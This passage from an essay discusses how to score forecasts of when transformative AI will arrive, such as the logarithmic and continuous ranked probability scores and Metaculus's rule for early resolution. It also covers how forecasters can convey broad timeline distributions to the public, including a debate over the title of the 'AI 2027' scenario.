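The logarithmic score gives no credit for coming close. If AI arrives in year 12, someone who was certain of year 10 does as badly as someone who was certain of year 100. The continuous ranked probability score corrects this. For every date, it takes the forecast probability that AI will have arrived by then and compares it with 1 if AI has arrived or 0 if it hasn't, then adds up the squared differences. The two people would score 2 and 88, where lower is better. This score suits planners who care about being roughly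 right, but it needs a cut-off date, because if AI never arrives the differences can add up without limit.

The main difficulty in judging these forecasts is that transformative AI will arrive at most once, so the worse forecaster could easily score better. Muehlbacher, commenting on Metaculus' record with AI questions, gives the example of forecasting the total on two dice. Only two times out of three does a perfect forecast beat one that gives every total the same probability, because the equal-probability forecast does better whenever an unlikely total comes up.

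Scoring each year as it passes helps only a little. If one person gives AI a 10% chance of arriving each year and another gives it 1%, five years without AI favour the second person by a factor of only 1.6. Such scoring also needs a rule for questions that resolve early. "Will AI arrive before 2040?" can resolve as yes at any time but as no only in 2040, so people could raise their scores by predicting nearly 100% at first and lowering it later. Metaculus prevents this by scoring the days after an early resolution as zero and still counting them in the average.

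Forecasters can build a track record much faster on nearer milestones, such as next year's benchmark results. A good record on those is some evidence that a person's distributions are about the right width, though it is weaker evidence for dates fifty years away.

### Telling people who don't want a distribution

One reader of Ord's essay liked broad distributions but didn't know how to explain them to friends. He had been telling people that AI could well come between 2030 and 2040, and most of them found that pathetically vague. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out AI arriving before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040.

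Ord's version is better because it doesn't imply that AI can't arrive before 2030, but it is still not quite right about later dates. His median is 2038, so "probably" means only slightly more than half on his distribution. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts give a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, although under a stricter definition, so whether Ord's sentence is true depends on who counts as a leading forecaster. The sentence also leaves out the one-in-ten chance Ord gives to a wait of more than a century.

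Another reader proposed giving three numbers (the 25th percentile, the median and the 75th) or five, with the 5th and 95th added. American colleges report the range of the middle half of their students' test scores, and school-leavers seem to understand it. For the woman, the three numbers are 9, 30 and 70 years. They leave out her 10% chance of arrival within four years, which may be what a government most needs to hear. Using five numbers would add a 5th percentile of 2 years and a 95th of more than 150, but if she gave "never" more than a 5% chance, she would have no 95th percentile to report.

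The first reader thought three numbers would confuse more than 90% of the people he knew. He may be right about percentiles, but most people can follow odds for a few familiar periods. The woman could say she sees about a one in eight chance of transformative AI within five years, a two in five chance within twenty, and a one in four chance that it takes more than seventy. That is short enough for a conversation, and people are unlikely to mistake it for a prediction of a single year.

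Ord thinks it is wrong here to avoid this problem as scientists often do, by saying nothing until the evidence is strong, because the stakes are high and policymakers need whatever partial evidence there is. But he also worries about complaints when a widely quoted year passes without transformative AI, since most people treat a named year as the point when they may start complaining. He expects some of these complaints in 2027 because of the *AI 2027* scenario.

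The same readers argued about that title. One of the scenario's co-authors said that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, but he moved it to 2028 when the draft was nearly finished. They kept 2027 because changing every date would have been a lot of work and the others still found that year plausible. The co-author thought any year between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles was acceptable for a scenario if the writers were open about it. A critic would have chosen a year between 2028 and 2030, so that the public wouldn't dismiss everyone in 2028. Someone else replied that it can be prudent to warn about an early danger even if it is less than 50% likely.

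A third reader compared the scenario to a project plan. Someone who adds up the time for every step may get four months, yet expect the work to take six because something usually goes wrong. Detailed stories about AI likewise tend to place its arrival too early, because it is hard to include delays that nobody can foresee.

This is a good defence of writing an early scenario, but a weaker defence of putting the year in the title. Many people will have heard the title without reading any explanation of it. A subtitle giving the chance that AI would arrive by the end of 2027 would have reached more of them.
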